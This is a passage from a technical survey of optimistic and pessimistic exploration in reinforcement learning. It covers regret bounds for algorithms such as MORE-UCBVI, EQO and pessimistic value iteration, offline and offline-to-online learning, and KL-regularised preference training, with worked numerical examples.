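The constants are large here too: in the example above, the bound falls below HK only after about 40 trillion episodes. The estimates are less extreme. After 10,000 visits, each batch holds about 15 observations. If the targets have a standard deviation of 1 and the batch averages are roughly normal, the eleventh-lowest average lies about 0.55 below the mean, and the extra 1 lowers it by a further sixteenth of the mean. For comparison, the plain Hoeffding bonus would be 0.27. Feige conjectured that the constant 1/13 could be replaced by 1/e, which would let the learner use about a fifth as many batches.

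The paper has no experiments. Cassel and Rosenberg cite the success of ensembles in deep reinforcement learning, but those systems use neural networks, and the paper leaves open whether its proof extends even to linear features.

### Language models

When a language model writes a response, the prompt is the first state, each token is an action, and the next state is simply the text so far. *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, which Tengyang Xie and colleagues published in 2024, uses optimism at that first state. It modifies direct preference optimisation, which trains a model π on judgements about which of two responses is better, with a penalty of weight β for departing from a reference model π_ref. For any reward r, the best policy under this penalty satisfies

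V(x) = r(x,y) − β·log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )

for every response y to a prompt x. Relative to the average reward of the reference model's responses, V(x) is therefore higher when π makes those responses less likely. The method adds a term to the training loss that pushes their log-probability down, while the preference data hold the model to what the judgements support. If the reference model gives two responses probability ½ each and π gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the implied value is 0.51β above the average reward. If π equals the reference model, the difference is zero. The learner needs no count or bonus for any individual response.

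For preference feedback in general, finding the most optimistic policy can be as intractable as GOLF's search. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces that search with randomly drawn reward parameters. Its proof, much like Russo's, bounds the underestimation using the probability that a draw is optimistic. When that probability is 0.16, this kind of argument makes the bound about six times larger.

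## Learning from a fixed dataset, where the sign is reversed

Optimism works because an overestimate leads the learner to the data that correct it. Often the learner cannot collect such data. A hospital, for example, may have years of treatment records but cannot let a program experiment on patients. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner receives a fixed dataset, computes one policy from it and never revises that policy. The exact formula for the loss still applies, because it holds for any estimates. But the own-path error is now the harmful term, and the learner can prevent it from increasing the loss by making ι non-negative.

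### Three sources of loss

In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call ι the model evaluation error and name each term of the formula after a source of loss. They call the policy term the "optimisation error", the best-path error the "intrinsic uncertainty", and the own-path error, with its minus sign, the "spurious correlation".

The best policy does not depend on the data, so in a one-step problem where each estimate is a plain average, the expected error in its estimated value is zero. The learner, however, chooses actions with high estimates, and an estimate can be high because the action is good or because the sampled rewards happened to be high. It therefore tends to pick actions that it overrates, even if each estimate is correct on average. Without new data, it repeats the mistake for as long as it uses the policy.

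### A rarely tried arm that looks best

Jin, Yang and Wang illustrate the problem with a bandit whose rewards vary around each arm's mean with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose one arm has mean 0.5 and 10,000 pulls in the data, while ten other arms have mean 0 and one pull each. The good arm's average is almost exactly 0.5. A single pull of a bad arm gives more than 0.5 with probability 31 per cent, so with probability 97.5 per cent at least one of the ten does so and the greedy learner picks an arm with mean 0.

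The highest of the ten rewards is 1.54 on average. With that value, the policy term is 0.5 − 1.54 = −1.04, the best-path error is about zero, and the own-path error is 0 − 1.54 = −1.54. The policy term plus the best-path error minus the own-path error is 0.5, which is the true loss. Deleting the ten single pulls would reduce this loss, but collecting more data on the good arm would not.

A margin of 3.49/√n covers the errors of all eleven averages at once with probability at least 95 per cent. If the learner subtracts this margin from each average, the good arm scores about 0.465, and a bad arm can score higher only if its single pull gave more than 3.95, which happens in about one dataset in 2,600. Adding the margin instead would make the learner almost always choose a bad arm.

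In problems with several steps, luck can also come from the transitions. *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary society in which good deeds make a good outcome more likely but do not guarantee it. A robot that learns from a few cases in which people behaved badly and ended up well may conclude that bad behaviour leads to good outcomes.

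### Pessimistic value iteration

The algorithm of Jin, Yang and Wang plans backwards as UCBVI does, but subtracts Γ:

Q̂ₕ = max{ 0, min{ rₕ + P̂ₕV̂ₕ₊₁ − Γₕ, H − h + 1 } }.

The learner then acts greedily on Q̂. Suppose that on the good event |(Pₕ − P̂ₕ)V̂ₕ₊₁| ≤ Γₕ at every state and action. Without clipping,

ιₕ = (Pₕ − P̂ₕ)V̂ₕ₊₁ + Γₕ, and therefore 0 ≤ ιₕ ≤ 2Γₕ.

Clipping preserves both bounds. The upper limit never takes effect on the good event, because the unclipped estimate is at most rₕ + PₕV̂ₕ₊₁, which is at most H − h + 1. Clipping at zero raises Q̂ₕ and so lowers ιₕ, but ιₕ stays non-negative because rₕ + PₕV̂ₕ₊₁ does. (The short derivation in the paper's main text assumes that clipping never raises the estimate, which is wrong in this case, although the conclusion holds.)

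In the formula for the loss, the policy term is at most zero because the learner is greedy. The own-path error is at least zero, so subtracting it cannot increase the loss. Only the best-path error remains:

V₁* − V₁^π̂ ≤ 2 Σₕ E_π*[Γₕ].

The bound depends only on how well the data cover the states and actions that the best policy visits, although the learner does not know which ones these are. It does not matter whether the dataset contains only these or also many bad actions. The theorem requires only that the recorded rewards and next states come from the process being learned. The data collector may have chosen the actions in any way, even in response to earlier results.

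Suppose the dataset contains n tries of every state-action pair on the best policy's path. For H = 10, the earlier Hoeffding amount is 26.9/√n, and if this amount is valid for V̂, the loss is at most 538/√n. Reducing this bound to 1 takes about 290,000 tries of each of these pairs and none of any other.

Pessimism also gives the user a lower bound on the learned policy's value before anyone tries the policy. The bound is V̂₁, because V̂₁ − V₁^π̂ is minus the own-path error. In the bandit example, the user would know that the chosen arm is worth at least about 0.465.

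*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) stresses that a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if that policy is not the best one. Suppose the best arm has mean 1.0 but only one pull, and another has mean 0.9 and 10,000 pulls. With the margin of 3.49/√n, the bound on the learner's loss relative to the best arm is about 7, which is useless. The bound relative to the other arm is 0.07, and that arm's mean is 0.1 below the best, so the learner loses at most 0.17 relative to the best arm.

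### Linear features and the lower bound

Online, a bonus that covers the error for V* can be enough. Offline, the proof needs V̂₁ ≤ V₁^π̂, and π̂ depends on the data, so a penalty for V* alone is not sufficient. For linear MDPs, Jin, Yang and Wang cover every possible V̂ and use the same bonus as LSVI-UCB with a minus sign. With β of order dH, the loss is at most

2β · Σₕ E_π*[ √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) ].

If the amount of data on the best policy's features grows in proportion to the number of episodes K, this bound is of order d^(3/2)H²/√K, up to logarithmic factors.

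The learner can avoid the cover by splitting the dataset into H parts and using a different part for each step. V̂ₕ₊₁ is then independent of the data at step h, and β falls to order √d·H. But each step has only K/H episodes, which increases the widths by a factor of √H. Overall, splitting multiplies the bound by √(H/d), which halves it for d = 40 and H = 10 but makes no difference for d = H.

Jin, Yang and Wang call their method minimax optimal up to factors of d and H. For every algorithm, they construct a linear MDP and a dataset for which the expected ratio of the loss to the sum of widths on the best policy's path is at least a positive constant. In this MDP, two actions lead to a rewarding state with slightly different probabilities, and the dataset is too small to show which is better, so no algorithm can remove the intrinsic uncertainty. The upper bound is still larger than this lower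 bound by a factor of order β, which is at least 100 for d = H = 10, ignoring constants.

The table compares the two cases for a greedy learner whose Γ covers the error for V̂ in both directions.

| | Learner collects data | Fixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of ι | ι ≤ 0, by adding Γ | ι ≥ 0, by subtracting Γ |
| Error term that drops out | Best-path error | Own-path error |
| Loss per episode, at most | 2ΣE_π̂[Γ] | 2ΣE_π*[Γ] |
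| Path on which uncertainty costs reward | The learner's | The best policy's |
| Does it shrink? | Yes, because each episode adds data on that path | No, it is small only if the dataset already covers that path |

### When pessimism is not the best choice

The optimality result depends on how one measures difficulty. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu et al., 2021) studies bandits with a fixed number nᵢ of recorded pulls per arm. Each arm's score is its average reward plus α/√nᵢ, where α is positive for an optimistic rule, zero for a greedy one and negative for a pessimistic one. For every α within the usual confidence range, the worst-case loss is of order 1/√(min nᵢ) up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible. The three rules are equally good by this standard because, in the worst case, the arm with the least data may be the best one.

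The three rules differ greatly on individual problems. If the ten arms pulled once each had mean 1 instead of 0, pessimism would choose the familiar arm and lose 0.5, while the other two rules would almost always choose correctly. Xiao and colleagues prove that no algorithm is close to optimal on every problem.

They still find reasons to prefer pessimism. Pessimism does well if the data cover at least one good arm, whereas optimism needs data on all the arms worse than some good one. With ten arms of which a random three have plenty of data, their loss bound for pessimism is lower than their bound for optimism in at least 99 per cent of cases. Pessimism is also optimal under a criterion that weights each problem by how hard it is to estimate the best arm's value. That criterion resembles Jin, Yang and Wang's, so the two papers disagree mainly about whether it should be the standard.

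**A policy that can adapt after deployment** can benefit from trying actions absent from the data. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) consider two arms, one worth 0.5 and one absent from the data. With a large enough penalty, the learner pulls the known arm in all 100 rounds after deployment. Their agent instead trains on many plausible models and learns a policy with memory, which tries the unknown arm briefly and then settles on the better one. It loses a little if the unknown arm is worse and gains much more if it is clearly better. This does not contradict the theorem for a fixed dataset, because the agent collects new data after deployment.

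Ni and colleagues limit overestimation without a penalty by simulating long stretches of experience in the learned models, so that the training target contains more predicted rewards and less of the learned value at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, that value has weight 0.95 after 5 steps but 0.08 after 256. The method still uses uncertainty, because it stops the simulation early where the models disagree too much. On 33 benchmark datasets, it performed about as well as leading pessimistic methods and set new records on seven. On realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data of moderate coverage. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also avoids pessimism and cites evidence that pessimism may hurt generalisation.

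**A penalty for leaving a reference policy** can make pessimism less important. Preference training for language models often includes such a penalty, KL(π‖π_ref)/η. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref·exp(ηr), so for rewards between 0 and 1 it gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its probability under the reference policy. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that plain estimates are enough with this penalty. If the data cover the reference policy, the number of samples needed grows like 1/ε instead of the usual 1/ε².

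The drawback is a factor that grows exponentially with η. Suppose the reference policy picks a bad response once for every 10,000 times it picks a good one, and the learner overestimates the bad one by 1 relative to the good one. The odds of the bad response rise to about 1 to 3,700 for η = 1, which is harmless, but to 2.2 to 1 for η = 10. Wu and colleagues used η = 1 in the simulations where greedy estimates did almost as well as optimistic ones, so those simulations do not test this weakness.

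Pessimism removes the exponential factor. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, subtract a count-based penalty and obtain a loss of order

min{ ηSAC/n, √(SAC/n) }

from n samples, with S contexts, A actions and logarithms omitted. C is the largest ratio between the best policy's probabilities and those of the reference policy. If the reference policy picks the best action at least a tenth of the time in every context, C is at most 10 for any η, whereas e^10 is about 22,000. Ji and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the 1/ε rate to the divergence with its arguments swapped, again using pessimism.

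Pessimism also depends on a reliable measure of uncertainty, which neural networks do not readily provide. Deng and colleagues train several value functions and use the disagreement among them as the penalty. Because this disagreement is a poor measure of uncertainty early in training, they first keep the policy close to the recorded actions and then gradually relax the constraint.

### Combining old and new data

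A learner that has a dataset and can also collect new data may need both signs. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, estimate each policy's value from all the data and compute a margin for the error. During learning they play the policy with the highest upper bound, and at the end they output the one with the highest lower bound. With N₀ old and N₁ new episodes, the final policy's loss is of order

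1/√( N₀/C + N₁ ).

Here C is at least 1 and rises as the old data become less informative about the best policy. The N₀ old episodes are worth N₀/C new ones. With 90,000 old and 10,000 new episodes, the old data reduce the loss bound by 68 per cent if C = 1 but by only 5 per cent if C = 90.

The regret during learning has a similar bound, of order N₁/√(N₀/C′ + N₁), but C′ measures how well the old data cover suboptimal policies. If all the old data come from the best arm of a bandit, they help the learner choose a final arm but do not rule out the others, so an optimistic learner still has to try the arms that the data don't cover. Which old data are most useful therefore depends on whether the goal is a good final policy or low regret during learning. Huang and colleagues show that both rates are the best possible in their dependence on the numbers of episodes and the coverage coefficients.

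With enough old data on the best policy's path, the learner does not need optimism. *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency* (2025) proves this for an actor-critic algorithm when the number of old samples is on the order of dH⁴/ε² times a coverage coefficient. This is probably because, in the formula for the loss, the old data limit the best-path error and the new data limit the own-path error, so neither error needs a particular sign. The old data may, however, come from an environment that has since changed. For linear mixture models, *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) gives a regret bound that takes the smaller of two terms, which protects the learner when the old data are uninformative.

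The choice between the two rules also depends on how long the learner will act. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) compares them on bandits with recorded pulls. If one arm has 9,900 recorded pulls and the other has 100, then, up to constants and logarithms, the pessimistic rule can fall short of the policy that collected the data by about 0.01 in a single round, and the optimistic rule by about 0.1. Over a million rounds, the worst-case regret relative to the best arm is about 1,400 for the optimistic rule and about 100,000 for the pessimistic rule, because the pessimistic rule may never try the better arm.

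The algorithm of Sentenac and colleagues switches between optimism and pessimism. It keeps a budget based on how far its guaranteed reward exceeds a safe benchmark, which is set slightly below the lower bound of the arm that pessimism would choose at the start. It pulls the optimistic arm when the budget allows and the pessimistic arm otherwise. A parameter α sets how much it may risk, and α = 0 gives pure pessimism. When the number of rounds is known, its guaranteed shortfall against the old policy is about 1+α times that of pessimism. Its regret bound relative to the best arm is close to that of optimism plus a term proportional to 1/α, which doesn't grow with the number of rounds apart from logarithmic factors. In their experiments, values of α between 0.1 and 1 worked best.

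## What the guarantee costs and methods that sometimes underestimate

A learner that collects its own data needs large bonuses to stay optimistic. To keep every estimate above its true value with high probability, each bonus must allow for the unluckiest average in the whole run. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per bound, the main term of a Bernstein bonus is 5.4 times the standard error of the average, while a typical error is about one standard error.

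The margin has to be even larger if the goal is low expected regret. When the good event fails, the proof can only bound the regret by HK, which adds δHK to the bound on expected regret. To keep this term small, δ has to shrink in proportion to 1/K. With δ = 1/K, the factor log(K/δ) inside the bonus is 2·log K, or about 27.6 for a million episodes. Its square root, about 5.3, multiplies every bonus and therefore their sum.

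Zamir and colleagues identify this fixed logarithm as the reason no earlier algorithm exactly matches the lower bound of order √(SAH³K). A better analysis of the same bonuses would probably not help. They point to lower bounds for bandits which show that the actual regret of the UCB rule, with a fixed logarithm in its bonus, exceeds the optimal rate by a logarithmic factor.

### A logarithm that shrinks with the number of visits

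Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck solved the bandit version of this problem in 2009 with a rule called MOSS. It replaces the fixed logarithm with roughly log(K/(An)), where n is the number of times the learner has pulled the arm. After K/A pulls, an arm's average has a standard error of at most about √(A/K). Underestimating the best arm by that much in all K rounds adds √(AK) to the regret, which is no more than the worst-case regret of any algorithm, so the learner no longer needs the extra margin.

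The algorithm of Zamir and colleagues, MORE-UCBVI, brings this idea to problems with several steps. It plans like UCBVI, but the main part of its bonus is, without constants,

√( (v/n) · max{ 1, log(B/(nv)) } ), with B = HK/(SA).

Here v is an upper estimate of the variance of the next-step value and is never below 1. With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, B is 100,000. For v = 1, the logarithm falls from 6.9 after 100 visits to 2.3 after 10,000, and stays at 1 from about 37,000 visits on. The bonus also has a count term of order H²S·log K/n, and the learner uses the larger of the two terms.

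These bonuses are too small to guarantee optimism, so the proof bounds the expected regret by two costs:

E[Regret(K)] ≤ E[ Σₖ (V₁* − V̂₁)₊ ] + E[ Σₖ Σₕ (−ιₕ)₊ ],

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The sum of (V₁* − V̂₁)₊ is the cost of under-optimism, taken at the starting states. The sum of (−ιₕ)₊ is the cost of over-optimism along the learner's path. In earlier proofs the cost of under-optimism was zero on the good event. Here smaller bonuses raise it and lower the cost of over-optimism, and the constant B sets the balance.

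### How a shortfall passes from one step to the step before

The usual induction relies on monotonicity: if V̂ₕ₊₁ is at least Vₕ₊₁*, the update preserves the order. Once some estimates may be too low, this premise can fail. Zamir and colleagues replace it with a stability lemma. Write U(V) for P̂V plus the bonus computed from V. For any two functions V and V′ with values between 0 and H,

U(V) ≥ U(V′) − (1 + 1/(16H)) · P̂(V′ − V)₊.

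If V is never below V′, the last term is zero and the lemma reduces to monotonicity. Otherwise, the update can fall short by only slightly more than the average shortfall at the next states.

Setting V = V̂ₕ₊₁ and V′ = Vₕ₊₁* gives a recursion for the under-optimism. On a high-probability event, for the best action in each state,

(Vₕ* − V̂ₕ)₊ ≤ ( (Pₕ − P̂ₕ)Vₕ₊₁* − ½Γₕ )₊ + (1 + 1/(4H)) · Pₕ(Vₕ₊₁* − V̂ₕ₊₁)₊,

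where Γₕ is the bonus computed from Vₕ₊₁*. So a nearly optimistic estimate at one step gives a nearly optimistic estimate at the step before. For H = 10, suppose the best action leads with probability 0.2 to a state that the learner underestimates by 0.1, and that half the bonus covers the local error. The estimate one step earlier is then too low by at most 1.025·0.02 = 0.0205. Over ten steps the factors of 1.025 multiply to only 1.28.

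The proof uses the other half of the bonus to replace P̂ₕ with Pₕ in the recursion. Repeated substitution then weights each local shortfall by the probability that the best policy visits that state and action in the true process. Because these probabilities are fixed, the proof only needs to bound the expected shortfall at each state, action and step, rather than guarantee a bound that holds for all of them at once. With P̂ₕ, the weights would depend on the same data as the shortfalls. In their acknowledgments, Zamir and colleagues credit OpenAI's ChatGPT models with helping to remove a factor of log S using the stability lemma.

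The remaining step is to bound the expected shortfall at a single state and action. Zamir and colleagues consider independent observations with variance σ² and a bonus containing the logarithm log(1/(nδ)). They show that, for suitable constants in the bonus, the probability that the average plus the bonus falls below the mean by Δ or more at some sample size is at most about 16δσ²/Δ², apart from a smaller term. The proof doesn't need a union bound over sample sizes. Large shortfalls are therefore rare, though small ones may be common, and integrating over Δ gives an expected shortfall of at most 8σ√δ. With δ = σ²/B, as in the bonus, this is 8σ²/√B.

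Since the variances along the best policy's path add up to at most order H², the under-optimism adds at most order H²/√B to the regret per episode. For the chosen B, this adds up to order √(SAH³K) over K episodes.

### The regret bound without logarithms

The sum of the bonuses has the same order. For a state-action pair with variance v and N visits at a given step, Zamir and colleagues prove that the main parts of the bonuses add up to at most

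6√B + vN/√B.

The sum has no logarithm because most of the first B/v visits happen when the logarithm is already small. Direct integration shows that those visits contribute about 2.8√B, compared with 10.5√B if the logarithm were fixed at 27.6. Over all SAH combinations of state, action and step, the two terms add up to order SAH√B + H²K/√B. A larger B raises the first term and lowers the second, and they are equal when B = HK/(SA).

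Without the variance inside the logarithm, the first term would be of order √(vB) for each pair, and the worst-case regret bound would be larger by a factor of H.

The errors in P̂ₕVₕ₊₁* need similar care. If the proof bounded the error at every sample size separately, the union bound would bring back at least a factor involving log log K. It therefore bounds the expected sum of the positive errors directly. The leftover from V̂ₕ₊₁ − Vₕ₊₁* contributes only at lower order. The result is an expected regret of order at most

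√(SAH³K) + H³S²A·(log K)².

This is the first bound whose leading term matches the lower bound up to a constant. The table compares it with the expected-regret rates that Zamir and colleagues list for earlier algorithms. The last column gives the logarithmic factor for a million episodes, ignoring constants.

| Algorithm | Leading term for large K | Logarithmic factor |
|---|---|---|
| UCBVI | √(SAH³K)·log K | 14 |
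| UCBMQ | √(SAH³K)·(log K)^(3/2) | 51 |
| MVP, analysis for every K | √(SAH³K)·(log K)^(5/2) | 710 |
| MORE-UCBVI | √(SAH³K) | 1 |

The lower-order term delays the benefit. For 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, ignoring constants, the leading term is 316√K and the lower-order term is 2,000,000(log K)². The leading term becomes the larger of the two only after about 4·10¹³ episodes, but their sum falls below the trivial bound HK after about 65 million.

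The published constants are also far too large for practice. The count term has a factor of 4,096. In a million-episode run of this example, the term would exceed the cap of 10 until the learner had tried an action in a state about 55 million times at the same step. A million episodes allow at most a million such tries, so every estimate would stay at the cap for the whole run. Zamir and colleagues expect that the constants could be much smaller.

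The bound converts to the optimal sample complexity of SAH³·log(2/δ)/ε² episodes, but only if ε is at most 1/(S·(log(eHSA))²) and δ is not exponentially small in SAH. In the example, ε must be at most about 0.0008, for values of up to 10. The proof also requires separate transition probabilities at each step, and Zamir and colleagues leave the case of probabilities shared across steps to future work.

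### Quasi-optimism

*Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Optimism* (Lee and Oh, 2025) introduced EQO, an earlier and simpler algorithm that also lacks strict optimism. Its bonus is a constant divided by the number of visits. Lee and Oh call its estimates quasi-optimistic, meaning that they may fall below the optimal value, but only by a known amount.

A single arm shows the idea. Suppose that with high probability the average of n rewards is too low by at most σ√(2L/n), where L is a logarithm. For any constant c > 0, the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means gives

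σ√(2L/n) ≤ c/n + σ²L/(2c).

EQO adds a bonus of only c/n. The estimate can then be too low by at most σ²L/(2c), however often the learner has pulled the arm. Suppose σ = ½, L = 10 and c = 100. After 10,000 pulls, the average may be 0.0224 too low and the bonus is 0.01, so the estimate may still be 0.0124 too low, just under the maximum of 0.0125.

With several steps, the permitted shortfalls could add up to something large. Lee and Oh bound the error in predicting V* at each step by

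λ·Var/(4H) + 3H·L/(λn),

where Var is the variance of V* at the next state and λ lies between 0 and 1. The bonus covers the part that shrinks like 1/n and leaves the variance uncovered. Under the best policy, however, the variances over an episode sum to at most H². If the recursion used the true transition probabilities, the total shortfall would be at most λH/4. It uses the observed frequencies instead, so the proof needs a somewhat larger bonus, 7H·L/(λn), and gives a weaker constant:

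V̂ₕ(s) ≥ Vₕ*(s) − (3/2)·λH.

An underestimate can still keep the learner away from the best action, but the loss is now limited. If the learner keeps playing another policy and comes to estimate its value accurately, that value is at most (3/2)λH below the optimum. With λ of order √(SA/K), up to logarithms, the shortfalls add up to order H√(SAK) over the run, which is the best possible rate when all steps share the same transition probabilities.

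Including the overestimation, Lee and Oh obtain a regret of at most

4HλK + 88·HSA·L²/λ + 168·HS²A·L²

for a constant λ, with L standing for several logarithms. A larger λ means smaller bonuses, which reduces the cost of exploration and increases the cost of estimation errors. Their final bound is of order H√(SAK) + HS²A, with a logarithmic factor of √(log(HSA/δ)·log(KH)) in the leading term. The algorithm needs no estimate of the variance, and the optimal values need only lie between 0 and H, so a single step may pay as much as H.

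For 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and δ = 0.05, the permitted shortfall is 9.2 for a run of a million episodes, 1.1 for 100 million and 0.12 for ten billion. Values are at most 10, so permitting a shortfall of 9.2 guarantees almost nothing. With all constants included, the regret bound falls below HK after about 280 million episodes.

The bonus itself is less extreme. For the million-episode run it is 1,492/n, which falls below the cap after about 150 visits and below the plain Hoeffding bonus of 26.9/√n after about 3,100.

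A fixed λ also limits the number of episodes in which the learner plays a policy that is not ε-optimal, however long the run. With λ = ε/(8H), the permitted shortfall is 3ε/16 and the limit is of order H²SA/ε² + HS²A/ε, up to logarithmic factors. For small ε, this limit grows like 1/ε², compared with 1/ε³ for the PAC-MDP argument.

Lee and Oh tested EQO on two versions of RiverSwim, one with 30 states and 120 steps and the other with 40 states and 160 steps. Over 100,000 episodes, EQO had lower regret and took less computing time than UCRL2, UCBVI with a Bernstein bonus, MVP and two other optimistic algorithms. They also observe that many algorithms with optimal worst-case rates do worse in practice than UCRL2, whose rate is not optimal. Experiments by Drago and colleagues suggest that constants could account for part of such differences, so the RiverSwim results do not isolate the effect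 of allowing underestimates.

### When the best action wins by a clear gap

All the rates so far grow like √K because, in the worst case, the best action is only slightly better than the others. Many problems are easier. The gap of an action is Vₕ*(s) − Qₕ*(s,a), the reward lost by taking it once and then playing optimally. Δ denotes the smallest nonzero gap.

The argument that limited the loss to 109 in the coin example works for any gap. In a bandit with bonus g/√n, an optimistic learner takes an arm with gap Δ at most 4g²/Δ² times, so it loses at most 4g²/Δ on that arm. The regret grows like log K because g² does.

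*Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* extends this to optimistic algorithms for problems with several steps. Its proof counts surpluses only while they are large compared with the gap. The bound grows like log K when the gaps are large and approaches the √K rate as they shrink. In *Q-learning with Logarithmic Regret*, Yang, Yang and Du (2020) prove that optimistic Q-learning has regret of order SA·log(SAT)/Δ times a power of H, where T = HK. This matches the lower bound in S, A and T up to a factor of log(SA).

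With linear features, the best result for large K and small Δ comes from Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. They prove that LSVI-UCB++, the algorithm with weighted regression and rarely changed value functions, has expected regret of order

d²H³/Δ + d⁶H⁵,

up to logarithmic factors. The earlier bound for LSVI-UCB was d³H⁵/Δ.

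Their proof charges each episode only at the first step where the learner takes a suboptimal action, because it loses nothing before that. Let L now be the number of episodes with such an action, and let X be the total amount by which the learner overestimates its own policy at those actions. If the learner takes a instead of the best action a*, then

Q̂(s,a) ≥ Q̂(s,a*) ≥ V*(s), while Q^π̂(s,a) ≤ Q*(s,a) ≤ V*(s) − Δ.

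Each such episode therefore contributes at least Δ to X, so L ≤ X/Δ. The usual analysis of the bonuses, restricted to these episodes, gives an upper bound on X of order

d√(H³L) + d⁶H⁵.

Replacing L with X/Δ and solving for X gives the result. The restriction to selected episodes is the difficult part, because the elliptical potential lemma requires a data matrix that grows by one observation at a time, and the selected episodes skip observations. Zhang, Zheng and Xue construct a second matrix from the selected episodes alone and show that its bonuses are at least as large as the real ones.

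For d = H = 10, the factor in front of 1/Δ falls from 10⁸ to 10⁵. But d⁶H⁵ is 10¹¹, so the new bound is smaller than the old one only for gaps Δ below about 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### The missing factor of d

Two lower bounds limit how much the regret guarantees can be improved. One applies to algorithms that use ridge regression and keep a bonus of the form β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) throughout learning, including LSVI-UCB and LSVI-UCB++. For any such algorithm and a large enough number of episodes, Zhang, Zheng and Xue construct a linear MDP in which its expected regret is at least of order d²H³/Δ. In this MDP, the learner must either keep taking suboptimal actions or estimate many unknown directions accurately. A sharper analysis of LSVI-UCB++ therefore cannot improve the leading term of its regret bound by more than logarithmic factors.

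The other lower bound applies to every algorithm and is of order

dH³·log K/Δ,

provided that K is at least (dH³/Δ²)². For d = H = 10 and Δ = 0.1, that is 10¹² episodes. It shows that the factor H³ and the growth with log K are unavoidable.

The upper bound is larger than this general lower bound by a factor of d. The proofs do not show whether a different kind of exploration can achieve regret proportional to d, or whether every algorithm's regret must scale with d², which would mean the general lower bound is too weak.

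The ellipsoid is a plausible source of the extra factor. Ignoring H, β² is of order d so that the confidence bound holds in all directions at once. By the elliptical potential lemma, the width can exceed Δ/β in about dβ²/Δ² episodes. Losing Δ in each gives a total loss of about dβ²/Δ, which is of order d²/Δ. A much smaller β would be enough for a single direction and data chosen in advance.

The logarithms also make the comparison less clear. In the example with 10¹² episodes, log K is 27.6, which is larger than d. Ignoring constants, the lower bound for every algorithm is then higher than the lower bound for ellipsoidal bonuses.

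### How optimism can neglect the most informative action

An optimistic algorithm can have much more regret than necessary on particular problems, even when its worst-case rate is good. *The End of Optimism?* (2016), by Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári, shows this for linear bandits with finitely many actions and normally distributed noise. It derives the lowest regret an algorithm can achieve on each problem as the number of rounds grows, and proves that every reasonable optimistic algorithm can exceed this regret by an arbitrarily large factor.

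For example, suppose the true weights are (1, 0) and the learner already knows the first one. Action a has features (1, 0) and value 1, action b has features (0.99, 0.02) and value 0.99, and action c has features (0, 1) and value 0. To rule out b, the learner must show that the second weight is below 0.5. Action c earns the least reward, but its reward depends only on that weight, so with the same noise, one try of c gives as much information about the weight as 2,500 tries of b.

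An optimistic learner stops taking c once the upper bound on the second weight falls below 1, because a is then certainly better than c. Suppose this takes m tries of c and the estimate is accurate by then. The margin shrinks like 1/√n, so reducing it to 0.5 would take 3m more tries of c, with a loss of 3m. The optimistic learner instead takes b, which could still be worth up to 1.01, and needs 7,500m tries at a loss of 0.01 each. Its total loss is 75m, which is 25 times as much. If b had features (0.999, 0.002), the ratio would be 250.

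Separate arms do not have this problem, because pulling one reveals nothing about another. Optimistic rules with well-chosen confidence bounds reach the lowest possible regret there for large K. The linear result suggests that an algorithm that chooses actions for the information they provide could improve on ellipsoidal bonuses, but it does not settle the factor of d in linear MDPs. Lattimore and Szepesvári's alternative reaches the optimal rate only in the limit. They call it extraordinarily naive and say its analysis is far from showing that it is optimal over a finite number of rounds.

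### Rare bad runs

A learner with small bonuses can have low expected regret but still occasionally get stuck and incur very large regret. Lin Fan and Peter Glynn showed that bandit algorithms tuned for the lowest expected regret on problems with gaps can have a probability of roughly 1/x that the regret exceeds x, so exceeding a threshold ten times as large is only about ten times less likely.

The algorithm of Khodadadian and Moharrami counters this with bonuses that grow with K^α under the square root. For a problem with minimum gap Δ, they show that the probability that regret exceeds x falls like exp(−x²/(H³K)), ignoring constants and logarithms. This holds for x from a baseline of order H³SA(S+K^α)/Δ up to about H^(3/2)·K^((1+α)/2). For larger x, their bound stays at about exp(−K^α). If the bonus uses the current episode number instead of K, the bound keeps falling, like exp(−(x/H)^α).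 They prove similar results for Q-learning.

A larger α thus makes very bad runs less likely but raises the bound on expected regret. The constants also limit the guarantee. For 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, Δ = 0.1, μ = 1 and α = ½, the baseline is below HK only after about 160 trillion episodes.

Lee and Oh (2026), in *Unified Framework of Distributional Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, consider this bound loose, partly because it contains both 1/Δ and √K. They extend EQO to the bonus

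min{ c₁/n, c₂/√n }

and derive regret bounds that hold for every δ without tuning the algorithm to a particular one. For a bandit with K rounds and the bonus c₁/n alone, the regret is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most

σ²K·log(4/δ)/c₁ + (3/2)·c₁A,

plus the sum of the gaps. Choosing c₁ = σ√(K/A) gives expected regret of order σ√(AK) without any logarithm, and a high-probability bound that grows only in proportion to log(1/δ). Lattimore and Szepesvári had conjectured that this combination was possible. The proof avoids a factor of log A by bounding the total noise from all suboptimal arms instead of the noise of each arm separately.

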